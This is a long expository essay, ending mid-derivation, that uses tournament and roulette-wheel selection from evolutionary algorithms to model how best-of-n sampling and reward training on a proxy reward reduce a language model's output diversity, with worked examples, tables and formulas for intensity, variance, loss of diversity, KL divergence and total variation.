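# Tournament and roulette-wheel selection as models of how optimising a proxy reward reduces output diversity

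## Selection in evolutionary algorithms and in language-model sampling

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by improving a population of candidates over many rounds, copying the better ones and altering the copies. A selection rule determines which candidates the algorithm copies. Two of the best-known rules are tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best, and roulette-wheel selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to its score. In the 1990s, researchers calculated how much such rules raise the average score and how much of the population they discard.

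People who build language models also select on scores. They sample several answers to a question and return the one that a scoring model rates highest, or they train the language model until high-scoring answers become common. Average scores go up, and the answers tend to become more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models. By their measure of meaning, the 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 fully distinct ones before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) and about 1.8 after it. Selection on a score cannot explain all of this loss, because in one branch of the family most of it occurred while the model was learning to imitate worked examples, before any reward was used. But selection is the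 part that has exact formulas, so it is worth asking how much of the loss they can account for.

### One round: score, select, vary

Stillwell (2001) divides each round of an evolutionary algorithm into three operations. The algorithm first computes each candidate's fitness, the score that the selection rule uses to rank or weight it. It then selects candidates based only on their fitness. Finally, it produces a new population by crossing over the selected candidates (splicing parts of two together) and mutating them.

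Only the last operation creates new candidates. Suppose the candidates are strings of four digits and fitness is the number of 1s. The strings 1100 and 0110 both score 2. Repeated selection can fill the population with copies of either, but it can never produce 1110. Crossover can produce it in one step by joining the first half of 1100 to the second half of 0110. Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* describes selection alone as a process in which individuals can only be born, live or die, and a birth is just another copy. In the usual scheme, the entire old generation dies every round, so only the number of copies each candidate receives matters.

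Stillwell points out that because selection depends only on fitness, a result about a selection rule holds for any evolutionary algorithm that uses it, whether the candidates are bridge designs, chess strategies or sentences.

### A language model's outputs as a population

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This distribution, before any selection or reward training, is the reference policy. It works like a very large population in which each output's share is its probability.

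Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a construction that makes the likeness exact. They place all the possible outputs end to end along a line of length 1, from lowest-scoring to highest-scoring, and give each a length equal to its probability. Sampling from the model is then the same as choosing a point u uniformly at random on the line and returning the output there. The point u is a score rank, so an output at u = 0.9 outscores about 90% of the model's samples. The construction assumes that no two outputs tie and that the number of possible outputs is finite, neither of which is very restrictive.

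An important difference between evolutionary algorithms and language-model sampling is what happens to rejected candidates. When an evolutionary algorithm passes over a candidate, that candidate is lost unless mutation recreates it. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from the reference policy and returns the highest-scoring one. This shifts the outputs users see towards high scores but leaves the model unchanged, so it can still generate the rejected outputs. Reward training changes the model itself, so the shift persists. With both best-of-n sampling and reward training, a "lost" output usually becomes less likely but seldom impossible.

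### Proxy reward and true reward

A shopper who sorts kettles by star rating wants a good kettle but selects on stars. The star rating is the proxy reward, the computable score that drives selection, and the kettle's quality is the true reward, what the shopper wants. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein compared user ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from the magazine Consumer Reports and found that the two did not converge. Of two products, the one with more stars performs better in objective tests only 57% of the time, de Langhe said in a 2016 announcement from CU Boulder, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

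Sorting by stars is a good way to find products with a lot of stars. It also narrows the shopper's choice as much as sorting by a flawless rating would, because the cut-off determines how many products drop off the list, however good or bad the ranking is.

Language-model developers optimise a proxy because checking an answer properly is slow. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples of qualities that humans have to judge with care. OpenAI therefore trains a reward model to predict human preferences and optimises the predicted score. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes such a score as "at best correlated with downstream quality". Researchers often have to stipulate a true reward to see how optimising the proxy affects it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trains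 a proxy on its labels, and tracks the gold score while optimising the proxy.

### Five measures on five answers

Blickle and Thiele (1995) analysed the common selection rules by their selection intensity, selection variance and loss of diversity. Language-model researchers more often use KL divergence or total variation distance. A population of five is enough to illustrate all of these measures.

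Suppose the prompt asks what to give a ten-year-old as a present, and a reward model has given five answers different scores, from 1 to 5. The selection rule draws two answers at random, allowing the same one twice, and keeps the one with the higher score. It does this five times to fill a new population. Of the 25 equally likely pairs, the top answer wins 9, and the others win 7, 5, 3 and 1.

| Answer | Score | Share before | Expected share after | Weight |
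|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kite | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| A chess set | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| A football | 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| A book token | 4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| A bookshop voucher | 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

Selection intensity, I, is the rise in the mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores before selection. The mean rises from 3 to 3.8 and the standard deviation is √2, about 1.41, so I = 0.8/1.41 ≈ 0.57. Dividing by the standard deviation makes I comparable between reward models that score on different scales.

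Selection variance, V, is the variance of the scores after selection divided by the variance before. Here it is 1.36/2 = 0.68, so selection removed about a third of the variance.

Loss of diversity, D, is the share of the population that the rule fails to select in one round. One round might pick the voucher twice, the book token twice and the football once, which drops the kite and the chess set and gives D = 0.4. An answer with selection probability p misses all five picks with probability (1 − p)⁵, and averaging this over the five answers gives an expected D ≈ 0.39. Most of that loss is due to chance, since a rule that ignored the scores and picked five times at random would still lose 0.33 on average. Motoki's *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* derives the general formula and finds that random picking discards about 35% of any population of ten or more.

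Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The kite loses 0.16 and the chess set loses 0.08, so the distance is 0.24. Blickle and Thiele estimated D with essentially the same quantity, the difference between the score distributions before and after selection, taken over the low scores that selection makes less common. Motoki showed by simulation that this estimate is too low, partly because high-scoring candidates can also go unpicked.

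KL divergence also measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of the share after selection multiplied by the natural logarithm of the share after over the share before. Here it is 0.18 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. OpenAI treats KL divergence as a measure of the amount of optimisation. If a developer resamples until an output falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives about 4.6 nats, far more than the 0.18 here.

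### The selection weight

The last column of the table gives the selection weight w(u), which is all we need to compare the rules. A candidate at score rank u, where u = 0 is the worst and u = 1 the best, is w(u) times as likely to appear after selection as before. The weights average 1 over the population because extra copies of one candidate take the places of others.

The idea has had several names. Goldberg and Deb defined an "assignment function" with the same property, though they put the best candidate at 0. Stillwell calls the quantity the reproduction rate, and its graph the selection profile. In work on language models, it is the density ratio to the reference policy. A proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) includes the fact that best-of-n never raises this ratio above n, so with two samples, no answer can more than double its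 probability.

Given w, the distances follow directly from their definitions, and D takes only a short calculation:

- total variation distance = ½ ∫ |w(u) − 1| du
- KL divergence = ∫ w(u) ln w(u) du
- expected D ≈ ∫ e^(−w(u)) du, for a large population and as many picks as members

The formula for D holds because a candidate of weight w has probability w/N of being chosen in each of N picks. The probability that it is never chosen is (1 − w/N)^N, which approaches e^(−w) as N grows. If every candidate has weight 1, this limit is 1/e, or about 37%, which is Motoki's limit for random picking.

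The formulas for the two distances also assume that no single output takes up much of the line. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Each output covers half the line, and its weight is the average over that half. However many samples a developer draws, the good output's probability can at most double, and the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

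None of the three formulas contains a score, so for a rule that uses only ranks, D and both distances don't depend on how the scores are spaced, whereas I and V do. If the bookshop voucher had a score of 10 instead of 5, every selection probability in the table would stay the same, but I would fall from 0.57 to 0.51 and V would rise from 0.68 to 1.14. The scores would then be more spread out after selection than before it, even though the population would lose exactly as many members as with a score of 5.

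### Three things called diversity

The spread of the scores and the number of distinct candidates that survive are separate quantities, and they can move in opposite directions. When people complain that a language model has become repetitive, they are usually referring to a third property, the variety of its texts.

Two of the five answers above suggest the same present, a book, in different words. Before selection, the chance that two answers drawn independently suggest different presents is 0.72. Selection favours the two book answers, and the chance falls to 0.53. If the reward model had instead given the book answers the lowest scores, 1 and 2, and moved the other three up, the same rule would have raised the chance to 0.73. All five measures have the same value in both cases. Motoki makes the corresponding point about genes. Researchers often track fitness diversity because genetic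 diversity takes a lot of computation to measure, but the amount of genetic diversity that selection removes depends on how the genes were arranged beforehand as well as on the selection rule.

Text can vary in several ways. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of Olmo 3 models went from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of varied wording while falling from 0.54 to 0.20 on a measure of varied meaning, so the trained models were telling much the same story in many different words. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety between repeated responses to one prompt from variety inside a single response that sets out several views, and notes that current models provide the second at the expense of the first. Dhingra also argues that the task determines whether variety is worth having. A question about the capital of France, for example, needs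 only one answer.

Selecting among the answers to one question leaves the answers to other questions unchanged, but training on one question can change the answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers a model gave to each question during reinforcement learning. The trained model gave fewer different answers than its base model even on unsolved questions, where every answer so far had been wrong and there was no correct answer to favour. The paper's explanation is that the model's range of answers narrows on the questions it has solved, and this narrowing carries over to the rest.

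Developers care most directly about selection intensity, I, because it is the gain in score. But knowing it may not be enough to work out how much of each kind of diversity a rule destroys. Stillwell plotted intensity, variance and loss of diversity for three selection rules and saw "no obvious relationship" between them. The five answers suggest why. A rule that returns the top answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random raises the mean score to 3.8, just as the pairwise rule does.

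| Rule and scores | I | V | Expected D | KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two, scores 1 to 5 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Better of two, top score raised to 10 | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Top answer 40% of the time, scores 1 to 5 | 0.57 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Two rules with the same I can therefore differ on everything else. But for a single rule with one adjustable setting, such as tournament size, applied to a known distribution of scores, the value of I determines the setting, which in turn determines V, D and both distances. Even then, I does not determine the variety of the texts, because that also depends on which meanings are at which ranks.

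## Tournament selection

Tournament selection fills each place in the new population by drawing n candidates at random, copying the one with the highest score, and putting all n back before the next tournament. Stillwell says n is usually less than ten. Goldberg and Deb credit the idea to unpublished work by Wetzel, which Brindle took up in a 1981 dissertation. Part of the method's appeal is that each tournament needs only the scores of its own candidates, so many processors can run tournaments at once, and the algorithm doesn't have to sort the whole population or add up its scores.

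The tournament size n is the only setting, and the selection weight follows directly from it.

### The weight of each rank

Take a large population and a candidate at score rank u. A random entrant ranks at or below u with probability u. The winner ranks at or below u only if all n entrants do, and because the draws are independent, that happens with probability u^n. So u^n is the share of the new population at or below rank u. The weight is the slope of this share as u rises:

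w(u) = n·u^(n−1)

Motoki gives the exact formula for a population of finite size N. The candidate in kth place from the bottom wins a contest with probability (k^n − (k − 1)^n)/N^n. With N = 5 and n = 2, the candidates have 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 chances in 25, the same figures as for the five present ideas above.

The best candidate has weight n, so a tournament of ten makes it ten times as common on average. A candidate in the middle of the population has weight 10/2⁹, or about 0.02, and almost disappears. The break-even rank u*, found by solving n·u^(n−1) = 1, is n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.50 for pairs, 0.63 for tournaments of four and 0.77 for tournaments of ten. Candidates below u* become rarer, so a tournament of ten makes about 77% of the population rarer.

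These weights are averages. When Stillwell ran tournaments of five on a population of 50, the best candidate should have left five copies on average, but it often left several more or fewer.

A tournament depends only on which of two scores is higher, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change any winner. A badly calibrated reward model therefore produces the same tournament winners as a well-calibrated one, as long as both rank the answers in the same order. Goldberg and Deb consider this an advantage of rank-based rules, because the pressure towards better candidates stays even throughout a run. Late in a search, when all the scores are close together, 9.98 beats 9.97 as surely as 9 beat 2 at the start, whereas a roulette wheel would give the two candidates nearly equal chances of selection.

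For pairs, the weight is 2u, which rises linearly from 0 at the bottom to 2 at the top. Linear ranking, which sorts the population and assigns weights that change linearly with rank, gives the same weights at its steepest setting. Goldberg and Deb showed that if the better of two entrants wins only with probability p, the expected result is the same as linear ranking with a gentler slope and a top weight of 2p. Blickle and Thiele also proved that the two rules correspond. In *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, Cantú-Paz ran both rules on the same problem and got the same results.

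In small populations, the match depends on whether the algorithm can draw the same candidate twice. If it can, the worst candidate is sometimes drawn only against itself and wins, which is how the kite kept 4% of the new population. Steepest linear ranking never selects the worst candidate. If the entrants have to be different, the two rules agree exactly. Linear ranking cannot go beyond a top weight of 2, while tournaments can be as large as the user likes.

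### Selection intensity and variance

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and measure them from the mean in units of the standard deviation. Selection intensity is then the average score of a winner, which is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

I = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z, so Φ(z) corresponds to the rank u. Cantú-Paz credits this result to Bäck and, independently, to Miller and Goldberg, whose *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* also extends it to inaccurate scores.

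For pairs, I and V can be found without an integral. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. For two standard normal draws, the expected average is 0 and the expected gap is 2/√π, so I = 1/√π ≈ 0.564. By symmetry, the larger draw has the same distribution as the negative of the smaller, so their expected squares are equal. These sum to 2, so each is 1, and the variance is V = 1 − I² = 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682.

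Larger tournaments raise the mean further and leave less variance. Increasing the number of entrants from four to ten raises I from 1.029 to 1.539 and lowers V from 0.492 to 0.344.

Further increases in I soon require many more entrants. The best of n entrants usually lies near the top 1/n of the distribution, and the share of a normal distribution above z shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n), and I grows at this rate when n is very large. The formula overestimates I because the tail is thinner than e^(−z²/2). It gives 2.1 instead of 1.5 for ten entrants, and 5.3 instead of 4.9 for a million.

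Blickle and Thiele's approximation, which Stillwell tabulates, subtracts a correction to give I ≈ √(2(ln n − ln √(4.14 ln n))). For ten entrants, this is 1.53. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the intensity as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for any n from 2 to 100 million. By this formula, a tournament needs nearly 600 entrants to have twice the intensity of one with ten.

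V also falls slowly as the tournament grows. Blickle and Thiele approximate it as 0.918/ln(1.186 + 1.328n) for n entrants, which gives about 0.28 for 20 entrants and 0.19 for 100. When two selection rules have the same intensity, Cantú-Paz suggests choosing the one that leaves more variance.

All these figures assume normally distributed scores. Spacing the scores differently changes I and V, even though the winners stay the same. The table compares the normal distribution with two others that have easy integrals, the uniform and the exponential. With exponential scores, a few candidates score far above the rest.

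| n | Even spread: I | Even spread: V | Normal: I | Normal: V | Exponential: I | Exponential: V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 4 | 1.039 | 0.320 | 1.029 | 0.492 | 1.083 | 1.424 |
| 10 | 1.417 | 0.083 | 1.539 | 0.344 | 1.929 | 1.550 |

The intensities are fairly close, at least for small tournaments, but the variances are not. A ten-way tournament reduces the variance by over 90% if the scores are uniformly distributed and increases it by 55% if they are exponentially distributed. The increase occurs because selection moves the population from the crowded low scores into the long upper tail, where the gaps between candidates are wide.

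### Two counts of what a tournament loses

Loss of diversity is the same for all three distributions, but Blickle and Thiele's estimate of it is lower than Motoki's exact count.

Blickle and Thiele's formula starts from the break-even rank. Candidates below u* make up a share u* of the population before selection and a share u*^n after it. The drop is their estimate of D:

D ≈ u* − u*^n = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

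For pairs, this is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Because the weights average 1, the population's loss below u* equals its gain above u*. The loss is therefore half of the total absolute change, ½ ∫ |w(u) − 1| du, which is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after selection. So in a large population the formula gives that distance exactly, regardless of how accurately it counts missing candidates.

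Motoki counted the missing candidates themselves. The same calculation as for the five answers, with the exact chance of winning a contest put in, gives the expected share that never wins:

D = (1/N) Σ (1 − (k^n − (k − 1)^n)/N^n)^N, summed over k from 1 to N

In a large population, the expected share of individuals never selected approaches ∫ e^(−w(u)) du, with w(u) = n·u^(n−1). For tournaments of two, the integral is (1 − e^(−2))/2, or 0.432, well above 0.25. Motoki found that the exact value is within 0.02 of the limit when N is 10 or more, so population size hardly matters beyond that.

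| n | Blickle and Thiele's estimate (total variation distance) | Motoki's expected loss, large N | Share that never enters a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.432 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.472 | 0.561 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.697 | 0.733 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.811 | 0.830 | under 0.001 |

The difference is clearest in the first row, where each contest has one entrant. There is no selection, so the total variation distance is 0, but random picking still loses the usual 37%.

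With pairs, both chance and selection remove candidates. The last column follows from the number of draws: N contests of n entrants make nN draws, and a candidate misses them all with probability of about e^(−n). For pairs, 13.5% of the population never competes, and a further 29.7% competes and loses every time. Splitting Motoki's integral at the median shows that even the upper half of the population loses about 23% of its members. The single best candidate wins every contest it enters, but is absent from the new population 13.5% of the time because it is never drawn. Blickle and Thiele's estimate omits all losses above the break-even rank. Larger tournaments have fewer of these losses, and the two counts converge.

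How much chance contributes depends on how the algorithm draws its candidates. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, isolated this effect by giving every candidate the same score. Ordinary tournaments then kept about 63% of the population in each round, whatever the tournament size. Drawing pairs without replacement kept 75%. In this method, the algorithm pairs off the whole population twice, so each candidate competes exactly twice. Stochastic universal sampling kept everyone. It gives each candidate a slice of a wheel proportional to its weight, then spins once, with N evenly spaced pointers. A candidate with weight 1.4 therefore receives one or two copies, and one with weight 0.4 receives one or none.

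The same reasoning works when the scores differ. Stochastic universal sampling always selects a candidate above the break-even rank at least once, and omits a candidate below it with probability 1 − w(u). The average loss over the population exactly equals Blickle and Thiele's estimate. When everyone competes twice, a candidate at rank u loses both contests with probability (1 − u)², which averages 1/3. So three procedures with the same weight, 2u, lose 25%, 33% and 43% of a large population.

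The extra losses may not do much harm. Stillwell compared ordinary tournaments of seven with stochastic universal sampling at the same weights, on three test problems with crossover and mutation. The two methods needed about the same number of generations to find the best solution. On a problem that rewards strings for containing 1s, for example, tournaments took 10.6 generations and universal sampling took 10.5, and on a harder problem they took 27.9 and 30.2. A third procedure, which added much more randomness to the number of copies, took 11.6 and 40.3 generations on the same two problems. These algorithms could recreate some of what they lost, though, unlike a process with no source of new candidates.

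Total variation distance is the right measure of a shift in a language model's output distribution. Motoki's count applies when a developer runs tournaments on a fixed pool of answers to fill a dataset of the same size, and wants to know how many of the original answers remain.

### Several rounds without variation

Goldberg and Deb analysed repeated tournament selection without crossover or mutation. Let Q be the share of the initial population that scores below some fixed level. A winner scores below that level only if all n entrants do, so the share after one round is Q^n. Each further round raises the share to the power n again, so after t rounds it is Q^(n^t).

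A tournament of size m turns Q into Q^m, so t rounds of size n have the same expected effect as one tournament of size n^t. Three rounds of pairs are equivalent to one tournament of eight, and ten rounds to one of 1,024. The rule holds only if the scores stay fixed and nothing new enters the population, which limits its use for models retrained on their own best outputs.

The mean score rises with the equivalent tournament size. If scores are normally distributed at the start, three rounds of pairwise selection raise the mean to 0.564, 1.029 and then 1.424 standard deviations above its original value. The total is less than three times 0.564, or 1.69, because each round raises the mean by about 0.56 of the current standard deviation, which shrinks from round to round.

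The n^t rule predicts expected shares, but not the number of distinct candidates that survive. Each round draws a new random sample, so chance losses accumulate. In a large population, one tournament round of size eight is expected to lose 69.5% of the original candidates, while three rounds of pairs lose about 77%, treating the number of copies each candidate leaves as a Poisson variable. The difference is much larger for the single best candidate, which has about a 19% chance of dying out over the three rounds, compared with 0.03% in one round of eight.

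If the best candidate does survive, its copies eventually fill the population. Goldberg and Deb define the takeover time as the number of rounds until all but one member of the population is a copy of the best. At the start, the share of other candidates is 1 − 1/N, and at takeover it is 1/N. Setting (1 − 1/N)^(n^t) = 1/N and taking logarithms gives n^t ≈ N ln N for a large population, so:

takeover time ≈ (ln N + ln(ln N))/ln n

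For a population of 256, that is about 10.5 rounds with pairs, 5.2 with tournaments of four and 2.6 with tournaments of sixteen. The number of rounds grows slowly with population size. With a million candidates, pairs need only about 24 rounds. Goldberg and Deb found that the underlying equation agreed well with a simulation using 256 candidates and tournaments of three.

Real evolutionary algorithms take longer to converge than selection alone, because crossover keeps producing candidates better than any in the starting population. Cantú-Paz ran a genetic algorithm with 500 strings of 500 bits each, scoring each string by its number of 1s. With only pairwise selection, the best string would take over a population of that size in about 12 rounds. With crossover, Cantú-Paz's approximation, (π/2)·√(string length)/I, predicts convergence in about 62 generations. Goldberg and Deb suggest using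 the takeover time as a guide to how long a genetic algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring.

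## Roulette-wheel selection

Roulette-wheel selection gives each candidate a slice of a wheel in proportion to its score, then spins the wheel once for every place in the new population. A candidate that scores 4 is twice as likely to be chosen on each spin as one that scores 2. Unlike tournament selection, which uses only the order of the scores, this method uses their sizes, so its strength depends on how far apart the scores are and on where the scale's zero is set.

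According to Stillwell, evolutionary algorithms used only roulette-wheel selection for about 15 years. It seemed intuitively right, and it gave the fittest candidate an exponentially growing number of offspring, as required by the Schema Theorem, an early theory of how genetic algorithms work.

### Intensity and variance of the plain wheel

Let the scores have mean M and standard deviation σ. A candidate with score s has weight s/M, so one that scores twice the mean leaves two copies on average. The mean score after selection is the average of s × s/M. Since s² averages M² + σ², the new mean is M + σ²/M. The rise is σ²/M, and dividing it by σ gives the selection intensity:

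I = σ/M

Population geneticists use the same expression. In *Derivation of Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the increase in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean.

For the variance, let z be the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the mean. The weight is then 1 + Iz. After selection, z has mean I, and z² averages 1 + γI, where γ is the skewness of the original scores (the average of z³). Subtracting the square of the new mean gives

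V = 1 + γI − I²

Roughly normal scores have no skew, so for them V = 1 − I² = 1 − (σ/M)².

The five ideas present have scores from 1 to 5, so M = 3 and σ = 1.41. The wheel picks them with probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, which gives I = 0.47 and V = 0.78. Pairwise tournaments on the same scores gave I = 0.57 and V = 0.68.

A tournament of a given size has the same selection intensity for all normal populations, but the wheel's intensity depends on the ratio of σ to M. Stillwell left the wheel out of a comparison of selection rules for this reason, although Blickle and Thiele derived all three of their measures for it. The wheel also selects weakly when scores are normally distributed. It cannot handle negative scores, so M has to be several times σ to keep them rare. With M = 3σ, only about 0.1% of scores are negative, but I is just 0.33. Matching the 0.564 of pairwise tournaments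 would require M = 1.77σ, which would make nearly 4% of scores negative.

### The position of zero

Adding the same number to every score changes M, and so the wheel's strength, without changing which answers are better or by how much. The table shows the five ideas present with different constants added to their scores.

| Scores | Mean | I | Chance of picking the worst | Chance of picking the best |
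|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 11 to 15 | 13 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 101 to 105 | 103 | 0.01 | 0.196 | 0.204 |

In the last row, the wheel is barely more likely to pick the best answer than the worst. If we instead lower the scores so that they run from −1 to 3, the worst answer gets a probability of −1/5, which is meaningless. With scores from −2 to 2, the total is zero and the probabilities are undefined.

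Software packages handle negative scores differently. ECJ, a Java library for evolutionary computation, accepts only scores of zero or more and treats zero as the worst. *Package ec.select* recommends tournament selection to anyone who just wants a good method. A function described in R Documentation's *Selection proportional to fitness (vector/matrix)* shifts negative scores into the positive range, with an offset of 1 by default. The offset matters a good deal. If the scores run from −2 to 2, moving the worst score to 1 gives the second row of the table, and moving it to 11 gives the third.

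Stillwell points out that a candidate with a fitness of 0.5 is better than one with 0.4, but not necessarily 25% better. Roulette-wheel selection still makes it exactly 25% more likely to be chosen on each spin.

This is a serious problem for reward models that learn from comparisons. A judge sees two answers to a prompt and picks one, and developers train the model to give each answer a score r such that

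P(judge prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the prediction nor the training loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero should be. If every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A plain wheel might then select strongly among the answers to one prompt and barely at all among the answers to another, even though both sets of scores have the same spread.

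### Exponential scaling

The usual remedy is to make each slice proportional to e^(r/β) instead of r. Adding a constant c to every score then multiplies every slice by e^(c/β), a factor that cancels when the slices are divided by their total. Negative scores also work, because an exponential is always positive. A candidate that scores one point higher than another is e^(1/β) times as likely to be selected, whether the scores are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102. A smaller β makes the wheel favour high scores more strongly. The same weighting, called exponential tilting, also serves as a training target for language models.

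With β = 1 and only two answers on the wheel, the probability of picking A is e^(r_A)/(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which is the preference formula above in another form. The wheel then picks each answer exactly as often as the reward model predicts a judge would prefer it.

Exponential scaling is still sensitive to the unit of measurement, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The plain wheel, by contrast, is unaffected by doubling the scores but sensitive to shifting them. Sensitivity to the unit is less of a problem for a reward model trained on comparisons. The data do fix the unit, because a one-point lead has to correspond to a 73% chance of being preferred.

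Stillwell describes another remedy, sigma scaling, which sets the weight to 1 + z/2. A candidate one standard deviation above the mean then gets 1.5 copies on average. By the derivation above, this fixes I at about 0.5 and, for symmetric scores, V at about 0.75, regardless of the scores' zero point and unit. But candidates more than two standard deviations below the mean would get negative weights, so a program has to set those to zero or a small positive number.

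One advantage of the plain wheel over the exponential one is that it optimises expected fitness when scores are noisy. Goschin, Littman and Ackley proved this for proportional selection in an infinite population in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. It holds because the slice is linear in the score, so an answer that always scores 3 has the same average slice as one that scores 1 or 5 with equal probability. On an exponential wheel with β = 1, the erratic answer's average slice is 3.8 times as large.

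Some methods for generating text already use an exponential wheel. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several solutions to a maths problem in parallel, one step at a time. After each step, they scored the unfinished solutions with a reward model and chose which to continue by spinning a wheel with slices proportional to the exponential of the score. They preferred this to keeping only the top scorers because a reward model makes mistakes, and a wheel gives lower-scoring solutions a chance to continue. They report that accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster with added computation than under deterministic search.

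### Repeated spins and takeover

Goldberg and Deb found an exact solution for each candidate's expected share of the population after many rounds of roulette-wheel selection with no mutation or crossover. If the population could grow without limit and each candidate left as many copies as its score f, each original candidate would have f^t copies after t rounds. Keeping the population at a fixed size scales every count by the same factor, so the shares are the same. A candidate's share after t rounds is therefore proportional to its original share times f^t.

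With exponential scaling, f^t is e^(tr/β), so t rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/t. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 select as strongly as one round at β = 0.1.

The β/t rule suggests how repeated resampling of unfinished solutions can go wrong. If a solution gets a high score early and keeps it, each round multiplies its advantage. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models are often overconfident about the first steps of a solution, when there is little evidence of whether it will succeed. A few solutions then dominate the sample, and the method discards others that might have turned out correct. To detect this, Giannone and colleagues calculated the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. It equals N when all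 N slices are equal and 1 when a single slice fills the wheel.

One method flattens the wheel by raising the temperature, which corresponds to β, when the effective sample size falls to half of N or less during the first half of a solution. On 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60% to 66%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 70.3% to 71.1%, which is one more problem solved.

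The plain wheel has the opposite problem, because its selection pressure weakens over time. Selection raises M and, as the population converges, lowers σ, and both changes reduce σ/M. For the five present ideas, I is 0.47 in the first round, 0.34 in the second and 0.25 in the third.

Goldberg and Deb calculated how long the best candidate takes to fill the population if the scores are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first round, the mean score is 1/2, so a candidate that outscores a fraction u of the population has weight 2u, exactly as in a pairwise tournament, but the two rules differ after that. After t rounds of the wheel, the share of the population scoring below x is x^(t+1). Ten rounds of the wheel are therefore equivalent to one tournament among 11 candidates, while ten rounds of pairwise tournaments are equivalent to one among 1,024.

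For a population of N = 256, takeover requires selection as strong as a single tournament with about N ln N, or 1,420, entrants. Pairwise tournaments reach that strength in about 10 rounds, while roulette-wheel selection takes about 1,400.

Exponential scaling does not solve this problem. With the same evenly spread scores, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time of about βN ln N, or 1,420 rounds for β = 1 and 142 for β = 0.1. The delay comes at the end, when only the top few candidates are left, because their scores differ by about 1/256 and their slices are almost the same size.

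Selection pressure is sometimes too weak from the start. Random strings of 500 bits, scored by their number of 1s, have a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so the plain wheel has I = 0.045, less than a tenth of the intensity of pairwise tournaments. Neumann, Oliveto and Witt proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Fitness-Proportional Selection* that evolutionary algorithms using the wheel very probably cannot solve this problem in polynomial time, however large the population. By Cantú-Paz's approximation, pairwise tournaments with crossover need about 62 generations.

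### The same gain from a tournament and a wheel

We can compare how much diversity the two rules remove by setting them to produce the same gain in score. When scores are normally distributed, the exponential wheel has simple formulas for most of the measures.

Let a = σ/β. The wheel multiplies the normal density, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), by a factor proportional to e^(az). Completing the square turns the product into a multiple of e^(−(z − a)²/2), a normal curve of the same width centred on a. Selection therefore moves the whole distribution up by a standard deviations without changing its shape:

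I = σ/β and V = 1

The weight is w = e^(Iz − I²/2). Its logarithm averages I² − I²/2 after selection, so

KL divergence = I²/2

The weight exceeds 1 wherever z is above I/2. The share of candidates above that point is 1 − Φ(I/2) before selection and Φ(I/2) after it. The difference is

total variation distance = 2Φ(I/2) − 1

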